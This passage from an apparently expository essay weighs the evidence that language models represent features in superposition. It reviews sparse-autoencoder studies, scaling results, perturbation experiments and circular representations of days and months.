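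Gurnee and colleagues say that superposition is a property of a whole layer, and that demonstrating it conclusively would require identifying more features than neurons. They probed for 21 compound words, far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in each layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also warn that a property which takes several neurons to detect may be a combination of simpler ones. For example, a layer could detect living female footballers with three dedicated neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for playing football.

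### The argument from how much models know

Gurnee and colleagues extrapolate from 21 compounds to the claim that there are more features than neurons by arguing from how much information language models store. They think that GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons, probably has information about more people than that. Most names span several tokens, so the model needs a nonlinear step to recognise the combination of tokens before it can supply facts about the person. The same applies to common phrases and other facts. If each of these needs a feature, there are more features than neurons, and the features must share neurons.

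The weak point in this argument is the assumption that each item needs its own feature. Thirty yes-or-no properties have more than a billion combinations, enough to give a distinct code to every person the model could have read about. Such a code would be hard for later layers to use, which is a reason to expect something closer to separate features. But that reason again depends on the convenience of directions, not on the amount of knowledge. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes an extreme alternative, in which a network memorises labels by storing them in the digits of its weights, without anything like features. The essay calls the known constructions too contrived for training to produce, but they show that memorising many things doesn't logically require many feature directions. A model may also recognise different people in different layers, whereas superposition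 requires more features than dimensions in the same layer.

A sceptic can accept that language models represent more things than they have dimensions and still deny that this supports the theory of superposition. Few people would have expected a network with a few thousand dimensions to represent only a few thousand things, and the fact that language models work at all nearly rules it out. Almost every alternative, including the view that activations have no tidy decomposition at all, predicts this too, so the observation does little to favour superposition. The theory also claims that the things represented have fixed directions, that few are active at once, and that later layers filter out the interference.

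This objection seems right, but it was still progress to rule out the simpler idea that each neuron represents one thing. That idea was a serious hypothesis and is still roughly true of some neurons. Showing that it fails as a general account does not establish which account should replace it.

### The output layer and the loss of larger models

If we count each token as a feature, we know how many features a language model has at its output. The model's last matrix has one row per token, and the dot product of that row with the final activation gives the token's score. A vocabulary typically has more than 50,000 tokens, while the final activation has at most a few thousand dimensions in most open models, so the rows cannot all be orthogonal.

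This is the clearest case of more directions than dimensions in a language model, but it is also an easy one. To predict a single token, the model only has to score that token above the rest, and two dimensions are enough for that, as in the circle example. Real models must also give suitable probabilities to many plausible continuations, but the output layer still doesn't have to recover the values of dozens of independent features at once, which the strong form of superposition requires.

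Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether this crowding could explain why the loss of language models falls as a power law in their size. They took the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues, gave the features different frequencies, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the feature directions, so the network leaves out rare features. A reversed version pushes every direction towards length 1, which forces the network to store every feature.

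The loss scales differently in the two regimes. With little superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). In this regime, the loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, which depends on the squared overlaps between feature directions. These average about 1/m, by the same calculation that gives the Welch bound. The loss therefore falls as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, but faster when the frequencies are very unequal.

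Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ depends on the model family and the test data but not on the size of the model. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, against a predicted value of 1. They also derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for another family, Chinchilla. The average squared overlap between rows of the output matrix fell roughly as 1/m, as predicted.

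Both exponents are close to 1, though each is about two error margins below it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because other explanations predict similar numbers. Random directions also have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so the measured overlaps don't show that training arranged the directions in any special way. Liu and colleagues mention a rival model in which the loss falls as 1/m because averaging over many units that do the same job reduces their independent noise. They think this model applies mainly to networks with spare capacity.

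Wider language models are usually deeper as well, so a fit of loss against width also includes the benefit of extra layers. Liu and colleagues argue that the errors due to width and depth should shrink at similar rates in well-proportioned models, but they do not know how the loss depends on depth. They also cannot yet explain why language models would be in strong superposition without the reversed weight decay that produced it most reliably in the toy model, though they suggest that training with cross-entropy may be responsible.

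The result therefore supports overlapping directions at the output, where the features are tokens. It does not measure features in the middle layers, the features researchers usually want a sparse autoencoder to find.

### Disturbing activations along feature directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more specific claim about the middle layers. A network that computes with features in superposition has to remove interference without removing the features, as Hänni and colleagues' construction does with extra layers. A disturbance along a single feature direction should therefore affect later layers more than an equally strong one along a mixture of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

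Their experiment uses an earlier finding that changes to an activation have almost no effect on later layers until they exceed a threshold. In Gemma-2-9B, they rotated the residual stream at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, without changing its length. They then found the smallest angle at which the median change near the end of the model, over 30 short texts, passed a set level.

They repeated this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of each pair. Let x₁ and x₂ be the parts of a disturbance that lie along the two directions, each divided by the amount that would reach the threshold alone. They fitted the curve

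x₁^p + x₂^p = 1

to the mixtures that just reach the threshold. If p is 2, the curve is part of a circle and only the overall size of the disturbance matters, so neither direction is special. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger than a disturbance along one direction to have the same effect. For an equal mixture it must be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3.

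The main candidate features were directions computed from contrasting sentences. For example, the average difference between activations on sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" gives a direction for gender. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 of these directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages. They also used directions from a sparse autoencoder and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers. The most demanding control was the average difference between activations on randomly paired texts, which is computed the same way but has no shared concept behind it.

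| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting sentences | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrasting sentences doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, and it held in five more models from different developers. It also held at other layers and with other measures of the effect. When the researchers gradually rotated the directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2.

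The differences are small, since a value of 2.3 means that an equal mixture has to be only about 5 per cent larger. This may be because the candidate directions are imperfect. In a toy network with 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. The effect in language models could therefore be larger for the true features, but the toy result doesn't establish this because the toy network is much simpler.

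Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim connect p to the number of features. When p is 2, a matrix with at most m non-zero eigenvalues determines the response, so the network cannot favour more than m directions over all others. A value above 2 removes this limit but doesn't show that the network exceeds it. A layer with m perpendicular features, each with its own threshold, would also produce a value above 2 without superposition. The experiment tested a few dozen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it is evidence that some directions are special, but not that there are too many to be perpendicular.

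Other mechanisms could explain the result. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the model may return disturbed activations to a curved surface on which normal activations lie, instead of correcting errors along fixed feature directions. In preliminary attempts to find features by maximising p, they found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

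### Adversarial examples and mixture-of-experts models

Superposition may also help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make large mistakes. Suppose a feature's direction has an overlap of 0.016 with each of 1,000 others, which is typical for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If an attacker changes each of the other features by 0.1, choosing the signs so that the effects add up, the reading of the first feature shifts by 1.6, more than its full value of 1. On ordinary inputs, most of these effects would cancel.

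In the toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to draw conclusions about real networks, because there are convincing explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

Later work has extended the comparison. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, an image classifier, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. It also proposes that an attacker's changes usually look like noise because they alter many features whose only connection with the target is an overlap in direction. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a related case with synthetic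 toy models and public datasets.

The causal claim is easiest to test in toy models, where an experimenter can make the features sparser and measure both superposition and vulnerability. In a deep network nobody has a list of the features, and an intervention meant to reduce superposition may change robustness in some other way. Evidence from an image classifier is only indirectly relevant to language models. Vulnerability to attack is therefore consistent with superposition, but we can't infer from it how many features a layer of a language model contains.

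Mixture-of-experts models contain many groups of neurons but use only a few groups for each token, so they can have far more neurons than an ordinary "dense" model for the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition, because features have less need to share neurons when extra neurons require little computation. The studies of language models described above used dense models, so they do not test this prediction.

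A good test would compare how many features can be recovered per neuron in a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model with similar losses. Comparing the proportions of polysemantic neurons would not be enough, because changing the initialisation alone can alter that proportion in a toy model. The result would depend on whether the comparison includes all neurons or only those in use for a given token.

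### Whether natural features are sparse and independent

The case for superposition in language models also depends on which features are studied, and the strongest evidence for shared neurons comes from features that are unusually easy to superpose. The 2022 toy models mostly used features that were rare and independent. Tokens are clearly rare. Liu and colleagues found that a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, the thousandth most common token would make up only about one in 11,000 tokens of text. Tokens are not independent, but their dependence makes superposition easier because only one token can occupy a given position. The same is true of the compound words that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

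Other properties are less suited to superposition. Almost every word has a part of speech, and if a document is in French, that is true of nearly all its tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also distinguish features that are either present or absent from continuous features, whose small values are hard to tell apart from interference caused by a large value of another feature. They suggest that a property such as "this text is in French" may behave like a continuous feature, because the model has to build it up from many small clues. That would fit their finding of apparently dedicated neurons for languages, but they caution that their results may not carry over to continuous features.

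One negative result from Gurnee and colleagues suggests that some properties are not sparse in the neurons. Probes for distinguishing true factual statements from false ones did poorly with few neurons and kept improving until they used about 1,024, when they reached 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers suspect that these probes detected a general pattern of unexpected text, not a feature for falsehood.

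Assuming that features are independent is even less realistic, and the correlations that Prieto and colleagues took from real text changed how their toy network stored its features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds that a single neuron may represent a weighted combination of correlated properties, and that people may not notice what connects them. The essay describes this as an unlikely explanation for neurons whose triggers are plainly unrelated. Where a neuron does represent such a combination, counting the properties separately would overestimate the number of features.

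Sparsity is also hard to measure because it depends on how finely one divides the features. "French" is active throughout a French document, whereas "French noun" and "French verb" are each active on only some of its words. Dividing features more finely makes each one rarer and increases their number, and both changes make superposition look more likely. According to the same essay, models of superposition restrict what can count as a feature by assuming sparsity. Estimating p or n for a language model therefore requires a reason, independent of the theory, for choosing one division over another.

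## What the autoencoders' own results say about superposition

Sparse autoencoders seem to provide a long list of candidate features from a single layer, which the other evidence from language models lacks. The usual argument is that a layer holds more features than dimensions because an autoencoder finds more interpretable latents than the layer has dimensions. This relies on the weak assumption that each of these latents is a feature.

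### The one-layer model

The best case for the inference is still the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on 100 billion tokens, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never activated in a large sample of text, and another 292 activated less than once per million tokens. That leaves 3,636 latents, about seven times the number of neurons. Even if only one in seven of these were a distinct feature of the network, the features would outnumber the neurons.

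One of the researchers rated 412 ranges of activity from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activity because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning at their strongest activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant that the latent or neuron seemed quite interpretable, and 0 meant that he could not even guess at a meaning. In an automated test, the language model Claude used descriptions of latents and neurons to predict which tokens they made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

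One latent in Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. No neuron resembles it, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When Bricken and colleagues fixed latents at high values while the model generated text, the text matched the latents' descriptions.

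Such interventions are valuable because the autoencoder is trained only on the activations, not on what the network does with them afterwards. But they cannot establish how many features there are, because the output scores in this model are roughly a linear function of the layer's activation. The effects of all 3,636 latents therefore fit into a space of at most 512 dimensions, and most of them are combinations of the others. Evidence for more than 512 features has to come from the match between when each latent is active and its effect on the output.

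A second model, trained from a different random start, gave a more specific sign of superposition. It also had an Arabic latent, whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first model's. Both latents raised the scores of Arabic tokens, but their effects on the rest of the vocabulary looked like noise, so their overall effects correlated at only 0.23. Superposition predicts this pattern because unrelated features overlap by accident, in ways that differ between networks. Shi and colleagues describe toy models by Olah and others in which interference produces similarly distributed effects, although Olah's group labels that report low-confidence. Another, simpler explanation is that training does little to constrain a latent's effect on tokens that the network already rules out in other ways.

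*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later extracted millions of interpretable latents from Claude 3 Sonnet and that OpenAI achieved similar results with GPT-4. These studies show that the method scales to much larger models. But the larger number of latents adds little to the case for superposition, because it depends on how many latents the researchers gave the autoencoder.

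### How the count changes with the dictionary

When a dictionary gets wider, several more specific latents often replace a single one. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

A split can reveal a distinction that the network makes. Of the three base64 latents, one prefers letters and another prefers digits. The digit latent lowers the scores of digits as the next token, which makes sense because two digits in a row usually form a single token, so a token with one digit is rarely followed by another digit. The third latent seemed to follow no rule at first, but it turned out to respond to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

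Other splits are harder to interpret. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in mathematics. The network might have a separate direction for each combination of word and context, or it might have one direction for "the" and another for mathematics and add them. With 20 common words and 30 contexts, the network would have 600 directions in the first case and 50 in the second. The same dictionary could fit either case, but a layer of 512 neurons would need superposition only in the first.

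The sparsity penalty pushes the autoencoder towards combinations, for the same reason that it favoured a merged direction in the "animal" and "dog" example. Bricken and colleagues accept that this may explain some of these latents, but they expect that the network has learned many of the combinations itself. If the network only added a direction for "the" to one for physics, it would raise the scores of everything that follows "the" and everything that occurs in physics. To favour the nouns that follow "the" in physics more sharply, it needs a direction for the combination. This is a good reason for a network to learn combinations, but we cannot infer from it how many the network has learned.

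Bricken and colleagues suggest that the true features form tight clusters, which a small dictionary summarises and a large one separates into individual features. They add that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question. Someone who only wants a useful description of a network can easily accept this, since a coarse dictionary is still informative. It is a more serious concession for the argument about superposition, which compares the number of features with the number of dimensions.

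Absorption affects what latents mean more than how many there are. In the "animal" and "dog" example, the two features still have two latents, but one latent has the wrong label. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any latent that responds to several features, and absorption in this sense makes the count too low. Widening a dictionary can make absorption worse. Shi and colleagues report that this happened for every design except one in a benchmark that widened dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

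Autoencoders trained on the same data also learn different features when their random starting weights differ, as Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025. Suppose two runs each produce 4,000 interpretable latents, and half of them have a counterpart in the other run. Counting every distinct latent gives 6,000 features, while counting only the shared ones gives 2,000. Further runs would usually raise the first number and lower the second. The shared latents are the only ones we have much reason to consider properties of the network, and even they might reflect a bias common to both runs.

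Even the latents within one run may not be distinct. Neel Nanda replicated the 2023 study on another one-layer model and found many interpretable latents, but more than half of all the latents were rarely active and had almost the same encoder weights. One input activated 95 per cent of these rare latents at once. He could not interpret the direction they shared, though it appeared again when training began from other random initialisations. Counting each latent as a separate feature would therefore have included thousands of near-duplicates.

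The comparison between the two one-layer models is the best available answer to these worries. For half of the latents in the first model, the most similar latent in the second had an activity correlation of at least 0.72. For neurons, the median was 0.46. Half of the 3,636 latents is about 1,800, still well above the 512 neurons. However, several latents in one model can share the same best match in the other, and similar activity may come from the text that both models processed. A latent for a single token would recur in almost any model, so the comparison leaves open how much of an autoencoder's success requires a trained network.

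### Autoencoders on random networks

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer and fitted a new dictionary to its activations. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

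Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. By automated scores, the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar between random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. The revised version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, covers several ways of randomising the weights and makes a narrower claim. It reports similar scores in many settings and concludes that a high average score does not by itself guarantee that an autoencoder has found features the network learned.

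In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter relayed the replies of Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers. The researchers accepted the result but thought the automated scoring explained part of it, which would help reconcile the result with the 2023 control. A latent for the token "file" is easy to describe and predict, so it can score as highly as one for a more abstract property. A person looking through the two dictionaries would still see that they differ.

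The result is also compatible with superposition in random networks. A random network gives each token in its vocabulary a random direction. These directions outnumber the dimensions, as they do at the output of a trained model, but a readout can still recover the one token at each position. If an autoencoder found thousands of single-token latents in such a network, they would correctly reflect that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, although it has learned no use for those features. Finding more interpretable latents than dimensions is therefore weak evidence that training has organised features in superposition, because a random embedding of the vocabulary is enough to produce them.

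### Autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Their main experiments used the middle of Gemma-2-2B, where the activation has 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

- one whose dictionary directions stay fixed at random values;
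- one whose directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random start stays at 0.8 or more;
- one whose encoder weights stay fixed at random values, so that training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.

If the usual tests detect real features, the ordinary autoencoder should do much better than all three. The table gives results for a design that keeps an average of 160 latents active. The probing score measures how accurately a single latent identifies a property such as a text's language, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score comes from swapping latents between subjects, for example from Tokyo to Paris. An ideal edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about it, such as the language people speak there.

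| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also measured the interpretability of 200 latents from each kind of autoencoder. One copy of GPT-4o-mini described a latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate it. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random start.

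The autoencoder with a random encoder shows most clearly why counting interpretable latents is a poor way to estimate how many features a network has. About 30 per cent of its sampled latents scored above 0.7. If the sample is representative, the whole dictionary has roughly 22,000 such latents, nearly ten times the number of dimensions. Yet each one only reads the activations along a random direction and applies a learned threshold. Similar texts tend to produce similar activations, so the few texts with the highest readings along an arbitrary direction may well have something in common. Few people would conclude from this that the network had 22,000 features along those directions.

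The autoencoder with nearly fixed directions is less damaging than its scores suggest. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so a direction of length 1 can have a learned part of length 0.6. If that part points along a true feature, the direction's cosine similarity with the feature is about 0.6, compared with typically about 0.02 for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The dictionary could thus contain much information about the features without matching any of them closely. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the learned part to about 0.31. The editing score then fell only to 0.68, and variance explained fell to 0.69, so even small adjustments to the directions are quite effective.

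Shi and colleagues also point out that training still changes the parts that the researchers did not fix. The interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An autoencoder could therefore learn to detect real features and still have a nearly random direction for each. Its high score would accurately reflect what the latents detect, but it would not be evidence that the dictionary had found the feature directions.

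The restricted autoencoders did not match the ordinary one on every measure. With three runs per setting, the ordinary autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained and in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and editing. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, all the autoencoders had editing scores close to 0.5, so this test had little chance of revealing a difference. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders, which seems right. Their experiments remove most of the support that such scores gave to the claim that the ordinary dictionary is right, without showing that it is wrong.

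### Measuring superposition by entropy

Bereska and colleagues replaced the simple count with one that gives less weight to latents with little activity. They add up the activity of each latent over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent i a share qᵢ, and the shares sum to 1. The "effective number of features" F and the degree of superposition ψ are then

F = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) and ψ = F/m.

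The negated sum is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when all shares are equal. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70 per cent of the activity and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so ψ above 1 indicates superposition.

In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true degree of superposition. In the language model Pythia-70M, it was highest in the early layers of neurons and then declined. It fell when training randomly switched neurons off, and it stayed at or below 1 in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, whose inputs are not sparse. It dropped sharply when a network that had memorised its training examples began to generalise.

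If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, as some have proposed, then training a network to resist them should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that the effect depended on the task and the size of the network. With a simple task and ample capacity, adversarial training increased the effective number of features while making the network more robust. The number fell with harder tasks or smaller networks. This pattern held for several architectures and image datasets, and it counts against a simple causal link from superposition to vulnerability.

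However, F measures the activity of a fitted dictionary, so the dictionary's faults affect it. It cannot exceed the number of latents. If a wider dictionary splits every latent into ten equally active ones, F grows tenfold even though the network is the same. Bereska and colleagues report that F levels off as dictionaries grow if the sparsity penalty is suitable, which suggests that unlimited splitting is avoidable. But the researcher has to choose the penalty, and can check that choice against known features only in a toy model.

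The measure can also miss superposition when some features are much more active than others. If one feature accounts for half of all activity and a thousand rare ones share the other half equally, F is about 63. A layer of 100 dimensions that represented all 1,001 features would then have a ψ of 0.63 and would appear to have more dimensions than it needs. The claim that F neurons are enough rests on Shannon's theorem about coding a sequence of symbols, and applying it to real-valued features that are active at the same time is closer to an analogy than a proof. The entropy is more useful for comparing similar networks with the same kind of autoencoder than for deciding whether features outnumber dimensions.

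### Tests with an independent answer

Artificial activations allow a direct check of whether autoencoders recover the true features, because the experimenter knows them. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average, so the features were in superposition by construction. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents, one for each feature. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

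The test was demanding because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference on a single reading is typically about half the size of a feature's value. Still, the fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. When some features were far rarer than others, as in real text, that design recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mostly those of the most common features. On real activations, the fourth design did not beat its random controls by a similar margin.

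When the true features are known, researchers can also check the evaluations themselves. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of evaluations and found that two of them should not be used. One of the two ranked a dictionary of true directions, with exactly the right values, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. According to Shi and colleagues, the audit used artificial activations with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and dictionaries of 4,096 latents. A standard probing score was above 0.99 for dictionaries whose average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

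With board games, researchers can test autoencoders on a trained network and know the correct answer. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karvonen and others of a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves. The researchers knew the position of every piece, so they could check whether latents corresponded to facts about the board. On a test of reconstructing the board, latents from the best dictionaries scored 0.85, latents from dictionaries fitted to a random network scored 0.01, and supervised linear probes scored 0.98. The gap between trained and random networks is large, in contrast to the automated interpretability scores, and it shows that autoencoders can find information that a network has learned. The probes' higher score shows that the dictionaries missed some of that information.

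Interventions can also distinguish trained directions from random ones if the task is specific enough. Makelov and others used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". They tested whether changing a few latents could have the same effect as replacing the activation with one from a sentence with different names. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with fixed random directions did markedly worse on this test than trained dictionaries. The trained directions therefore give better control over this part of the network's behaviour. However, the test involves only a few properties of a sentence, which could easily fit into separate dimensions without superposition.

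A test that supports superposition would have to show that the number of features levels off above m as the dictionary grows, after removing duplicates and latents that are only sums of others. The nearest result concerns weights rather than activations. Bushnaq and others split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple components. Shi and colleagues report that the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available varied eightfold. In the same comparison, transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, used more latents whenever more were available. The stable count is encouraging because the researchers did not choose it. But these components are spread over all the model's weight matrices, so their number cannot be compared with the number of dimensions in one layer.

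## Features that are not single directions: circles, curved surfaces and nonlinear codes

Most of the evidence so far relies on the assumption that each feature adds one fixed direction to the activation, scaled by the feature's value. This assumption can fail to different degrees. A feature may occupy a plane instead of a line, a quantity may follow a curve through several dimensions, or the activation may not be a sum of separate contributions at all. A sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions in every case, so the list alone does not show which case applies.

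### Circles for days and months

The smallest departure is a feature with more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write the activation as

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … ,

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the few dimensions that the feature occupies. A feature counts as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude may fail this test because they could be independent. The breed of a dog may fail it because each breed could have a direction of its own, with only one active at a time. Points spread around a circle pass, because knowing one coordinate always restricts the other.

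Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features. They grouped latents whose dictionary directions were similar, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score for how hard a group is to split. In Mistral 7B, days and months also formed circles.

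To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144. The patching experiment then had three steps:

1. Find the plane in which the activations on the word "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on come closest to a circle.
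2. Move the activation to the point on the circle that belongs to a different day.
3. Replace everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts, so that no other copy of the original day remains in that activation.

In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane the autoencoder found worked nearly as well as one fitted to the prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and by 2.58 with the fitted plane.

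The experiment shows that two dimensions are enough to convey the day named in the prompt to the later layers, but not that the model adds days by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B also represents months in a circle but does not use that circle to add months. To find the month six months after August, the model adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal addition, rather than every 12.

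A circle is weak evidence for a two-dimensional feature. In the toy network of Prieto and colleagues, the months formed a circle even though every word was a one-dimensional feature by construction.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

If the circle of days represents time as a continuous quantity, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time, such as late on Monday. If the days are instead seven separate features whose directions share a plane, that point need not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found some support for continuity in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday and "very early" moved it towards Sunday.

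Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation on "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moves of the same size outside the circle's plane, along a direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle's plane.

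When a prompt leaves it uncertain which of two days is meant, the activations don't fall between those days on the circle either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", they stayed close to the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days. They moved towards the centre as the prompt became less certain, and were 21 to 27 per cent closer to it when the prompt favoured neither day. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between.

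The last result is less conclusive than the others. Part of the stepwise change comes from the output scores of the seven weekday names, which are separate tokens however the model represents days internally. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those names, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Days of the week are also discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might give a different result.

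The findings fit the original assumption of one direction per feature surprisingly well. The circle could be a small case of superposition, in which seven features, one for each day, have evenly spaced directions in a two-dimensional plane. Later neurons could still distinguish the days, as they can with compound words, because only one day is named at a time. The distance from the centre would be the feature's value, which would explain why that distance falls when the prompt makes the day less certain.

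### What an autoencoder does with a plane

If a feature does fill a circle continuously, four latents are enough to rebuild it, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes. The L1 penalty encourages the use of more latents, because representing a point between two axes with a single latent that points straight at it incurs a smaller penalty than using both axes, as in the "animal" and "dog" example. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. When a feature's values spread evenly over all directions in its space, adding any new direction within that space to a perpendicular set lowers the average loss, provided that the penalty is not too strong. The proof assumes the best possible latent values for each activation and does not cover designs that fix the number of active latents.

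A limit on the number of active latents has a similar effect. If only one latent may be active for each point on the circle, N evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to sin(π/N) times the radius. Keeping the error below 10 per cent of the radius takes 32 directions, and keeping it below 1 per cent takes 315. This growth in the number of directions is one source of feature splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi show that for a d-dimensional feature and a limit of k < d active latents, the number of directions must grow at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d−k)/k) as the permitted relative error ε shrinks.

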